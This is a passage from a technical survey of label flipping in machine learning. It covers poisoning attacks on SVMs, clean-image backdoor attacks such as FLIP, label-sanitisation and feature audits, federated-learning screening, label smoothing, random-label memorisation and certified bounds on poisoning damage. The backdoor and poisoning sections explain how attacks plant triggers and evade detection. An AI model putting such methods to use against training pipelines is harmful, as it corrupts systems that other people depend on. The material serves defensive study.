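The RBF machine was easier to attack because a flip can bend its boundary locally. On all ten data sets, reducing it to guessing took fewer chosen flips than random ones. The linear results were more mixed. On the dna data the attack needed slightly more flips than random flipping did, and on four sets it needed more than a cruder rule that flips the labels of the points furthest from the original boundary. That rule could also push the RBF machine's error above 50%, at which point a defender could do better than guessing by reversing every prediction.

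Biggio and colleagues had also proposed a defence. An SVM's training depends on the labels only through the products yᵢyⱼ for pairs of examples. If each label flips independently with probability μ, the expected product for two different examples is multiplied by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 at μ = 0.1, while the product of a label with itself is always 1. Their correction applies this factor to every pair of different examples, which makes the SVM rely less on a few influential points. Xiao and colleagues found that the corrected SVM resisted random flips but remained highly vulnerable to chosen ones, as expected, since the correction is derived from an average over random flips. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) later combined the two lines of work in a wider comparison of heuristic attacks on linear and non-linear SVMs.

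### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

The most damaging flips often lie far from the decision boundary, where they also look most out of place. Paudice and colleagues based a defence called label sanitisation on this pattern. For each training example, the method finds the k most similar examples. If the most common label among them has a share of at least η (a threshold between 0.5 and 1), the example receives that label. Otherwise it keeps its own.

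They tested the rule with a linear classifier on breast-cancer diagnoses, spam and handwritten 1s and 7s, using 100 training examples from each data set. When their greedy attack flipped 20% of the labels, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on the digits. Sanitising the labels before training brought the error back to about its level before the attack on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. The defender chose k using 100 examples that the attacker couldn't touch, so the method needs a small trusted data set.

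The rule depends on an example's neighbours mostly having correct labels. Suppose an attacker flips 5 labels in a cluster of 20 identical points, and k is 19. Each flipped point has 15 correctly labelled neighbours and 4 flipped ones, so the rule restores its correct label. If the attacker flips 11, each of the 9 remaining correct points has 11 flipped neighbours and 8 correct ones. With η = 0.5, the rule relabels all 9 wrongly, so the whole cluster is mislabelled. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated flips, and attacks designed to avoid detection, to future research.

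Sanitisation also makes mistakes where classes overlap, because an unusual but correctly labelled example can have neighbours from the other class. When there was no attack, sanitisation slightly increased the error. Raising η reduces these mistakes but leaves more of the attacker's flips in place.

### Hidden triggers from labels alone

A backdoor is a response that a model has learned to give when its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern over an image. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing the labels is enough, so even models trained on untouched images, which had seemed safe, can have backdoors.

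FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues, can teach a model to respond to a trigger pattern that appears in none of its training images. Each training example changes the model's parameters through a gradient that depends on both the image and its label. FLIP selects wrong labels for ordinary images so that their combined gradient resembles the one that images with the trigger would produce. The trained model then ends up close to one with a conventional backdoor.

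They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They used a wave pattern as the trigger and aimed to make a ResNet-32, a standard image network, classify trucks with the pattern as deer.

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered trucks classified as deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
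| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

Relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen source-class images achieved a success rate of only 16.2%. Flipping all 5,000 training images in the class raised this to 94.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 83.0% because the model had largely stopped recognising the class, with or without the trigger.

FLIP's success rate depends on the network and the trigger. With 1,000 flips, it fell to 48.0% on VGG, another type of network, and to 21.2% when the trigger changed only three pixels. The attacker also needs to know much of the training set. Knowing 40% of it gave a success rate of 62.5%, and knowing 20% gave 15.7%. Knowledge of the network mattered less. With 1,500 flips, labels designed for a ResNet-32 still achieved a 98.0% success rate on a ResNet-18.

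Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, found FLIP more fragile. In their tests, it was highly sensitive to the victim model's architecture and failed on harder data sets such as Tiny-ImageNet, where Jha and colleagues' own success rate had levelled off at about 57%. The results may differ partly because Xu and colleagues required the trigger to work on images of every other class, which is harder than redirecting trucks alone.

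Their own attack finds a kind of variation that occurs naturally within classes, such as a background colour, and uses it as the trigger, relabelling a few images that show it strongly. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on all six data sets while changing at most 0.5% of the labels outside the target class, and it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the attacker has to supply a new image's true class to produce the trigger for it.

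### Checking labels against features that never saw them

Jha and colleagues tested three defences that search a trained model's internal features for unusual examples. With 1,000 flipped labels, the wave trigger still succeeded more than 96% of the time against two of them, but the third, SPECTRE, cut its success rate to 1.3%. Dey and Islam examined the drawbacks of that protection, and why such searches often work poorly, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026).

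A network trained on flipped labels may learn to represent the mislabelled images like members of their false class, which would make the flips harder to detect from its features. One test of this ran the same nearest-neighbour check on three sets of features, with 1,500 labels flipped to make the network classify dogs as cats when a trigger is present. The score was the probability that a flipped label looks more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. The check scored 0.546 on features from the poisoned network and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. It scored 0.995 on features from the same network trained on clean labels, so fitting the wrong labels had caused the low score on the poisoned network.

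Their best audit compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class, deletes images that fit another class much better than their labelled class, and retrains the network. In the truck-to-deer attack, it deleted 6% of the data and cut the success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE cut the rate to 1.0% but deleted 20% of the data, and the retrained network was less accurate. The dog-to-cat attack had a success rate of 94.7% without a defence, 51.3% with SPECTRE and 24.3% with the audit. Ordinary confusion between dogs and cats accounts for about 6%.

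The audit misses flips between classes that look alike. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel without making them disagree with most of their neighbours. They found 265 dog images that could be relabelled as cats in this way, but no truck images that could be relabelled as deer. Attacks on two other pairs of similar classes also kept success rates of about 24% after the audit. Overlapping classes had caused problems for label sanitisation too, and better features reduce the overlap but do not remove it.

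A high detection score did not guarantee a safe model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959 on the dog-to-cat attack, and the class-average audit scored 0.951. After each method deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the audit. The score measures how well a method ranks all the images, but a defender deletes only the ones ranked most suspicious.

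An attacker who knows the audit can also avoid it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose flips that looked unsuspicious to the class-average audit, it caught only 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour check caught 58.5%. Choosing flips this way weakened the attacks, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence. But the attacker in this test only chose which labels to flip, and one who redesigned the whole attack around the audit might do better. The results also may not carry over to medical scans or other unfamiliar images, because DINOv2 already separates the CIFAR-10 classes well.

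### When participants hold their own labels

All these defences need access to the training data. In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data and train on it locally. They send only model updates to a coordinator, which averages them into a shared model. A participant can flip any number of its own labels, and the coordinator cannot inspect them.

In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), participants report how accurately the shared model predicts their local labels. If most participants are honest, the model's predictions don't match flipped labels, so attackers report low accuracy. The coordinator reduces the weight of participants who report below-average accuracy and eventually excludes those who stay far below average. In tests where 40% of participants swapped digit labels in pairs, such as 0 with 1, accuracy averaged 97.1% over training,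 compared with 51.9% for plain averaging. The method identified every attacker without excluding an honest participant.

These attackers flipped all their labels and reported their accuracy truthfully. The method relies on protected software to prevent false reports and has no other defence against them. A participant who flips only some labels is harder to catch, because the penalty grows with the square of the accuracy gap. Flipping a tenth of the labels incurs roughly a hundredth of the penalty. An honest participant with unusual data can also look like an attacker.

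The coordinator need not rely on reports if it has some correctly labelled data of its own. *BRFID* (2026), a study of federated intrusion detection, found that a participant that flipped 60% of its labels lowered the accuracy of its own local model by 15.6 percentage points. A shared validation set would reveal this drop, but it becomes clear only at flip rates of about 40% or more.

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, test each update on 1,000 images held by the coordinator. They reject updates that perform much worse than others in the same round or point in an unusual direction. In their experiments, 10 of 50 participants were attackers who relabelled every digit as the next one. With plain averaging, final accuracy had a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 32.8 points across five runs. Much of this spread may be due to chance, because each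 round used 10 participants drawn at random. Attackers made up at least half of them in about 2% of rounds, or roughly two rounds in a run of 100.

Screening raised the final accuracy to 98.4% and rejected 95.8% of the attackers' updates, along with about 10% of honest ones. When participants had very different mixes of digits, screening rejected 88.6% of the attackers' updates and 23% of honest ones, and accuracy was 95.3%. Giving suspicious updates less weight instead of rejecting them led to a slightly higher accuracy in that case, 96.4%, because the model could still learn from honest participants with unusual data.

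Label flipping is weaker when participants adjust only the last layer of a model that has already been trained. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) studied such a model for recognising sketches and found that flips worked only when attackers relabelled most of the images in the targeted class. This fits the thousand-point example, where a simple model withstood wrong labels until they formed a majority within a group. The defence they tested, FLTrust, gives weight to updates that point in a similar direction to an update the coordinator computes from 1,000 trusted images. It reduced the attack's success rate from 12.6% to 0.8% but offered no protection when every participant was malicious, because the coordinator then had no honest updates to combine.

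## Random flips and softened labels as regularisers for deep networks, 2015 to 2019

Random label flips had improved ensembles of decision trees since 2000, but an ensemble of hundreds of deep networks would take hundreds of times as much computation as one network. From 2015, engineers added label noise when training a single network, either by softening every label slightly or by randomly flipping a few labels at each step. The two methods have the same average loss but have given different results in practice.

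### Softened labels

A network that chooses among K classes computes a score for each, known as a logit and written z_k, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k is the target and p_k the predicted probability for class k. An ordinary label y sets the target to 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the loss is −log p_y. No finite logits bring this loss to zero, so training keeps pushing the labelled class's logit further above the rest. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) argued in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that a network certain of every training label may have overfitted, and that large gaps between logits make it slow to adapt because the gradient on each logit, p_k − q_k, never exceeds 1 in size.

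Their remedy, label smoothing, takes a small share ε of the target away from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

q′_k = (1 − ε)q_k + ε/K.

With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. Replacing the original label one time in ten with a random draw from all ten classes gives the same probabilities. Szegedy and colleagues motivated smoothing this way, as the average effect of randomly dropping labels during training. The label is wrong 9% of the time rather than 10% because the draw sometimes returns the original class.

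"Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision" tested label smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing lowered the network's error from 23.1% to 22.8%.

### One average loss

The two methods agree on average because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Let ỹ be the label after a random draw. The loss on it is −log p_ỹ, and its average over the draws is

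E[−log p_ỹ] = −Σ Pr(ỹ = k) log p_k = −Σ q′_k log p_k,

which is the smoothed loss. The gradients agree on average too. Nothing in this argument depends on the network's design, but it does hold the parameters fixed while averaging over the labels.

With two classes and a flip rate of 0.1, the best log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20, as in the thousand-point example. The average loss is 0.325 at that value and rises to 0.602 at log-odds of 6, because the loss on each flipped label is much larger. On clean labels, the same increase in confidence would reduce the loss from 0.105 to 0.002.

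With K classes, the loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, this gap is 4.5 with 10 classes and 9.1 with 1,000.

Random flips still affect individual steps differently from smoothing. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, the smoothed loss for that image has zero gradient. With random draws, the gradient on the correct class's logit is −0.09 in 91% of steps and +0.91 in the other 9%. These gradients average to zero over time, but they keep the parameters moving, and research since 2020 has examined where the parameters end up as a result of this movement.

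### DisturbLabel

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, used actual random flips to train image classifiers. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples with their original labels.
2. For each example, draw a label at random. With C classes and a noise rate α, the original class has probability 1 − α(C − 1)/C and every other class has probability α/C.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the drawn labels and update the parameters.
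4. Discard the drawn labels and move on to the next batch.

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, an image gets its correct label with probability 0.91 and each wrong label with probability 0.01, matching the smoothed targets above. Over 100 epochs, it gets a wrong label about nine times and any particular wrong label about once, so the network has no consistent error to memorise. Xie and colleagues interpreted the method as an implicit ensemble because each training step resembles one on a different noisy copy of the data.

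They compared it with dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified. LeNet is a small network originally designed to read digits.

| Data and network | No regulariser | DisturbLabel | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.50 | 20.26 | 19.42 | 19.18 |
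| CIFAR-10, larger network | 11.23 | 9.82 | 9.69 | 9.45 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, randomly cropped and mirrored images | 9.29 | 7.93 | 7.08 | 6.98 |

Xie and colleagues used a noise rate of 20% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, and halved it when they added dropout, since the two together could regularise too strongly. Adding flips to a network with dropout reduced the CIFAR-10 error by only 0.1 to 0.24 percentage points, so most of the benefit of the two methods overlapped.

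The flips helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the MNIST training set, or 600 images, they reduced the error from 10.92% to 6.38%, a relative reduction of 42%. With 10%, the error fell from 2.83% to 1.89%, a reduction of 33%. The reduction on the full set was 23%. One would expect this pattern from a method that prevents memorisation, because each of the 600 images came up 100 times as often as in training on the full set.

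When Xie and colleagues randomly flipped some training labels on ImageNet, AlexNet's error fell from 43.1% to 42.8%. They had also reduced the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.43 for that run, so the flips may not account for all of the improvement.

In *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization*, Kim, Lukashonak and colleagues (2021) repeated some of these comparisons five times each. LeNet's average error on MNIST fell from 0.86% to 0.64%, close to the original result. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%, and for the deeper ResNet18 the change from 8.1% to 8.0% was well within the variation between runs.

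Kim and colleagues also proposed Directional DisturbLabel, which flips labels only where the network already predicts the correct class confidently. They count a prediction as confident if the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the label is at least 0.5. This threshold is low, since with 10 classes an image can pass when the network gives its class a probability of just 16%, provided the rest is spread evenly. The method therefore spares mainly the images that the network has hardly begun to learn or gets badly wrong. With LeNet, its error was lower than DisturbLabel's on CIFAR-10 (22.6% against 23.8%) and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes (56.4% against 58.8%). In most other comparisons the two methods had about the same error.

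### Flips against soft labels

Xie and colleagues also trained LeNet on soft labels equal to the average of their randomly flipped labels. Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was nearly the same as with ordinary labels, while DisturbLabel clearly improved it. They concluded that soft labels lack the regularising effect of random flips. Both methods have the same average loss, so any such difference must come from the random variation in the flipped labels.

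Later comparisons mostly favoured smoothing. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next word in a text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. After they tuned both methods, perplexity on test data was 77.7 with random label noise and 76.6 with smoothing, compared with 78.4 with ordinary labels. A direct penalty on confident predictions reduced it further, to 74.7. In speech recognition, smoothing cut the rate of misrecognised sounds from 23.2% to 21.6%, but on MNIST its gain over dropout was within the margin of error.

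*Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with five networks and three runs of each. The table gives average test error in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary labels | DisturbLabel | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 20.62 | 20.91 | 20.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.21 | 22.12 | 21.20 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.34 | 20.99 | 20.12 |
| ResNeXt29-2x64d | 20.92 | 21.64 | 20.34 |
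| ResNeXt29-32x4d | 20.85 | 21.69 | 19.56 |

DisturbLabel did worse than ordinary labels on all five networks, while label smoothing clearly helped two and made little difference to the others. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error of 23.68% with ordinary labels, 23.59% with DisturbLabel and 22.82% with smoothing.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite effect of flips on CIFAR-100, where DisturbLabel reduced ResNet18's error from 30.6% to 28.0%. They tuned the noise rate for each data set, whereas the 2020 comparison kept each method's original settings. Their network also had a much higher error without DisturbLabel, so there may have been more overfitting for the flips to reduce.

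The finding that soft labels do nothing is based on one small network and two data sets, and it does not extend to larger networks. The jitter from random flips does seem to matter, since two methods with the same average loss can differ by as much as two percentage points. It did more harm than good in the larger networks, but it can help elsewhere. Huang and colleagues proved that fresh flips restrain memorisation in an idealised setting.

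### Calibration and distillation

Label smoothing changes a network's confidence more reliably than its accuracy. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10, rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved much more. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence, fell from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet.

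Rescaling all the logits by one constant after ordinary training also reduced the calibration error, to 0.021 and 0.022, without changing the labels. In a translation model, however, rescaling did not improve translation quality as much as label smoothing did.

Smoothing made distillation less effective. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Müller and colleagues trained a teacher on MNIST with dropout and ordinary labels. Its error was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. When they trained the teacher with smoothing instead of dropout, its error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%.

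They argue that the teacher's small probabilities for wrong classes carry useful information, such as how closely a particular 7 resembles a 1. Smoothing trains the teacher towards equal probabilities on all the wrong classes, which erases these differences. Random flips give the same targets on average, so they would probably erase the differences too.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputed how general this cost is. In its experiments on image classification and translation, smoothing usually left the relations between classes intact and was compatible with distillation. The exceptions were data with many rare classes and tasks with more classes.

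Smoothing has since been applied to language models, whose calibration can worsen when developers fine-tune them on example answers. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that smoothing helps to preserve calibration, but that it had little effect on models with large vocabularies and small internal layers, which cannot easily become overconfident.

### Networks that fit random labels

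Label smoothing and random flips redrawn during training both give the original label the most weight on average. The opposite extreme is to replace every label once with a random class and keep the replacements throughout training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. A small version of the Inception network fitted the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

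Training used the same settings as for the true labels and took only a small multiple of the usual time. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. With dropout and a penalty on large parameters, it still learned 91.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a modest network is enough for such memorisation. For n distinct inputs of d numbers each, they constructed a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that can produce any desired outputs. The network projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and gives each input its own hidden unit, which is active only for that input and those further along the line. The first unit's output weight sets the output for the first input, the second unit's weight corrects the output for the second without changing the first, and so on. For 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel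 values, this takes about 103,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

These results undermined a standard explanation of why trained networks work on new data, which is that they can represent only fairly simple rules. With true labels and no added regularisers, the same network also reached zero training error, but it classified 85.8% of test images correctly. Its capacity was the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training effectively confined networks to simple rules, their training error on the random labels would have been high.

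*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that a network trained on random labels does more than memorise individual examples, because its weights also become aligned with the main directions in which the images vary. Starting from these weights can make a network easier to train on real labels, although the study also found cases where it hurt.

### A hundred random labels for each correct one

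Networks can also learn from labels that are mostly wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept every correctly labelled MNIST image and added 100 copies of each, with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. Because some random labels are right by chance, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, still classified 91% of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels for each correct one, a deep network reached 85%.

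At this level of noise, it is almost impossible to tell the correct digit from the labels of one image. The true digit appears 11 times on average and each other digit 10 times, but these counts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3. But MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit. Over all of them, the true digit appears about 66,000 times and each other digit about 60,000 times, with a standard deviation of only about 230. A network that treats similar images alike can therefore find the correct digit easily.

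This pooling requires enough data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. The theory of the 1980s fits this increase well. For two classes, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. If each correct label comes with r random ones, 1 − 2η becomes 1/(1 + r), and the predicted increase is (51/11)², or about 21-fold.

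Rolnick and colleagues also separated the average effect of the noise from its fluctuations. In an infinitely large batch, r random labels per correct one would give exactly the smoothed loss with ε = r/(1 + r), which is 0.99 for r = 100. When they trained directly on this loss, accuracy did not fall as r rose, even with extreme smoothing. With actual random labels, the fluctuations did reduce accuracy as r rose, and more so with smaller batches, in which the random gradients cancel less completely.

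The results of Rolnick and colleagues are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. When every label is random, no class is more common than any other among similar images, so a network can lower its training loss only by memorising. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, so the correct class always stayed the most common. Their repeated images also had contradictory labels that no network could fit, but the results were essentially the same when the random labels went to different images.

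Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels randomised. The networks still fitted every training label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching chance level only as the labels became completely random. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones.

Deep networks' tolerance of label noise has a limit that an attacker could exploit. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the noise towards one wrong class, accuracy stayed high until that class was almost as common as the correct one. They limited their conclusions to non-adversarial noise.

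### Random labels as a measure of memorisation

Training a network on random labels shows what it could memorise, but not how much it does memorise in ordinary training. To measure this, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each training image a second label, drawn at random once and then fixed. They attach an extra output layer that is trained to predict this label from the network's internal features. The extra layer's errors don't affect the rest of the network, which trains on the true classes as usual. Since the second label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images.

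On ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the images' random labels correctly, out of 100,000 possible labels. So the network had kept enough detail to recognise most of its training images individually, although it only needed to identify their classes. In a test on CIFAR-100, dropout, penalties on large weights and label smoothing all lowered the layer's accuracy.

Becker and colleagues then turned the measurement into a regulariser by penalising the network whenever the extra layer predicted a random label correctly. This pushes the network towards features that do not identify individual images. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. When they reshuffled the random labels at every epoch, the extra layer could not learn them and test accuracy did not improve, so the gain came from reducing memorisation.

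On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation is useful when a class has too few examples to reveal its general features, because a new image may still resemble one that the network remembers. In support of this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they used most of the training set. In a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalty prevented the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images. Part of the loss on CIFAR-100 occurred because some test images are near-copies of training images, and the penalty did less harm on a test set without them.

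## The first upper bounds on the damage from poisoning, 2017 to 2018

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Dey and Islam's audit, for example, failed once the attacker took it into account. An upper bound on the damage avoids this weakness because it covers every attack within a stated budget, including unknown ones. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also distinguishes defences built around known attack strategies from those that limit the effect of any strategy.

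Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed such bounds for defenders who remove outliers before training. They describe poisoning as a game with three moves:

1. Nature draws n clean training examples.
2. The attacker, who knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm, adds εn examples with any inputs and labels.
3. The defender removes outliers and fits a model to the rest by minimising a convex loss. The defender's score is the model's average loss on new data.

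Here ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so ε = 0.3 means 300 poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones. The attacker can add examples but not alter existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues consider this realistic because anyone can contribute data by opening a user account, while changing stored data requires breaking into the system.

The defender needs a filter because a single extreme example can sometimes move a model arbitrarily far. Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters based on the centroid of each class, which is the average of its inputs. The sphere filter removes examples too far from the centroid of their labelled class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. The feasible set, F, contains every combination of input and label that passes both filters.

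### From test loss to a bound

The defender wants to know the highest test loss that any attack could cause. Nobody can compute this directly, so Steinhardt and colleagues take four steps to replace it with a quantity that can be computed.

**Test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data.** This approximation holds if the training set is large and the model's parameters are limited in size, since such a model cannot fit the clean training data well and still do badly on new data. However, the formal allowance for error can be large. For 13,007 training examples and 95% confidence, it is about 0.028 times the largest score the model can give an input. If that score is 10, the allowance is 0.28, well above the bounds of less than 0.1 they later computed.

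**The loss on the clean data is at most the loss on all the data.** Losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned examples' losses cannot lower the total. This inequality always holds, but it makes the bound too high if the model fits the poisoned examples badly.

**The attacker uses only examples that pass the filter, and the defender trains on all of them and all the clean data.** A real filter would also remove some clean examples, which makes the analysis harder. Steinhardt and colleagues found similar results either way but did not prove that the difference is harmless. Under this assumption the trained model is the one with the lowest loss on the combined data, so the worst case is

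M = max over poison in F of [min over θ of (1/n) × total loss on clean and poisoned data].

**Letting the attacker move second can only help the attacker.** In M, the attacker commits to the poison and the defender then picks the best θ. Swapping the maximum and the minimum reverses the order, and an attacker who sees θ first can do at least as much damage. For a fixed θ the attacker's best choice is also simple, because each poisoned example adds its own loss separately. The attacker finds the one feasible example with the highest loss and repeats it εn times. M is therefore at most the minimum over θ of

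U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of any example in F).

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, so a poor choice of θ makes the bound looser but still valid.

To illustrate the bound, suppose the clean data are 1,000 examples with one feature, 500 positive ones at x = 1 and 500 negative ones at x = −1. The model's score is θx, and the loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθx). If the filter allows a distance of 0.5 from each centroid, positive examples must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and negative ones between −1.5 and −0.5. At θ = 2, every example that passes has a loss of zero, so U(2) = 0 and no attack can raise the loss.

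If the filter allows a distance of 1.5, an attacker can place a positive label at x = −0.5. For any θ of zero or more, that example has a loss of 1 + 0.5θ, which gives

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + 0.5θ).

The minimum is at θ = 1, where U = 1.5ε, or 0.45 for ε = 0.3. An attacker who adds 300 such examples brings the loss on the combined data to 0.45. But training still gives θ = 1, which classifies every clean example correctly with zero loss. All of the 0.45 is loss on the poisoned examples, which was counted as damage in the second step.

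### Finding the bound and an attack together

U(θ) is convex when the loss is convex, so an algorithm can minimise it in small steps. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm runs for εn rounds. In each round it finds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current θ, computes U(θ), and records the lowest value so far as U\*. It then adjusts θ to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that example.

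The examples found, one per round, form a candidate attack. Training on the clean data plus these examples gives a loss that cannot exceed M, because M is the loss under the worst attack. M therefore lies between this loss and U\*, and the gap between those two values is the most that a better attack could raise the loss or a tighter bound could lower U\*.

Online learning theory gives an upper bound on this gap. An online learner's regret is the total loss of its successive models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Each successive model's loss is a value of U(θ), so the average of these losses is at least U\*. The best single model's average loss is the loss from training on the clean data and the candidate attack. The gap is therefore at most the average regret, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The bound requires a convex loss, so it does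 not apply to training all the layers of a neural network.

In the reviews published by the NIPS conference (2017), one reviewer was puzzled that the candidate attack in the lower half of the argument need not be the best one, but later accepted this. Another asked for reassurance about the approximations, and a third warned that readers might misinterpret the word "certificate". The third reviewer's concern seems fair, because the approximations in the first and third steps mean that U\* is not strictly a proven bound on test loss, even when it is computed exactly.

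### Resilient images and vulnerable text

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter, which knows the true centroids of the classes. No real defender has this information, but a data set that is vulnerable even with an ideal filter is a cause for concern. They set the filter's thresholds to exclude about 30% of the clean data and trained linear support vector machines on four data sets:

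- MNIST-1-7 consists of 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s.
- Dogfish consists of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network.
- Enron consists of 4,137 emails, 30% of them spam, represented by counts of 5,166 words.
- IMDB consists of 25,000 positive and negative reviews, represented by counts of 89,527 words.

On the two image sets, the attack came very close to the bound, and the bound was low. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss. With 30% poison, the bounds limited test error to 10% on either set, and the highest error in any attack was 4%. Under Kearns and Li's limit on malicious noise, this much poison could force an error of 30% on the worst possible data. The image data are far from that case because their classes are well separated, which leaves an attacker few places where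 a poisoned example would do harm.

The text data were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison (750 reviews) to IMDB raised test error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which make the feasible set larger without moving the classes further apart. A filter wide enough to accept most genuine reviews will therefore also accept harmful ones.

The bounds on text were well above the damage the attacks caused. Word counts must be whole numbers, but the bound ignores this restriction to keep the calculation manageable. The poisoned data in an actual attack must have whole-number counts, and for IMDB the researchers could only get them by rounding fractional counts at random. The true worst case could therefore be much worse than the 23% the attack reached.

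A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that already include the poison, so the attacker can also shift the centroids. In the one-feature example, with a true centroid at 1 and an allowed distance of 1.5, a positive label can go no lower than x = −0.5. If the filter instead uses the average of all examples labelled positive, an attacker who adds 300 of them at one position pulls the centroid towards that position and can place them as low as x = −1.4, beyond the centre of the negative class. With only 50 added examples, the limit is −0.65, so a small budget gains little.

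The experiments followed this pattern. With up to 5% poison, the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was only 0.13, but with 30%, the filter failed on both image sets.

| Data set | Centroids used by the filter | Poison added | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | more than 35% |
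| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | more than 20% |

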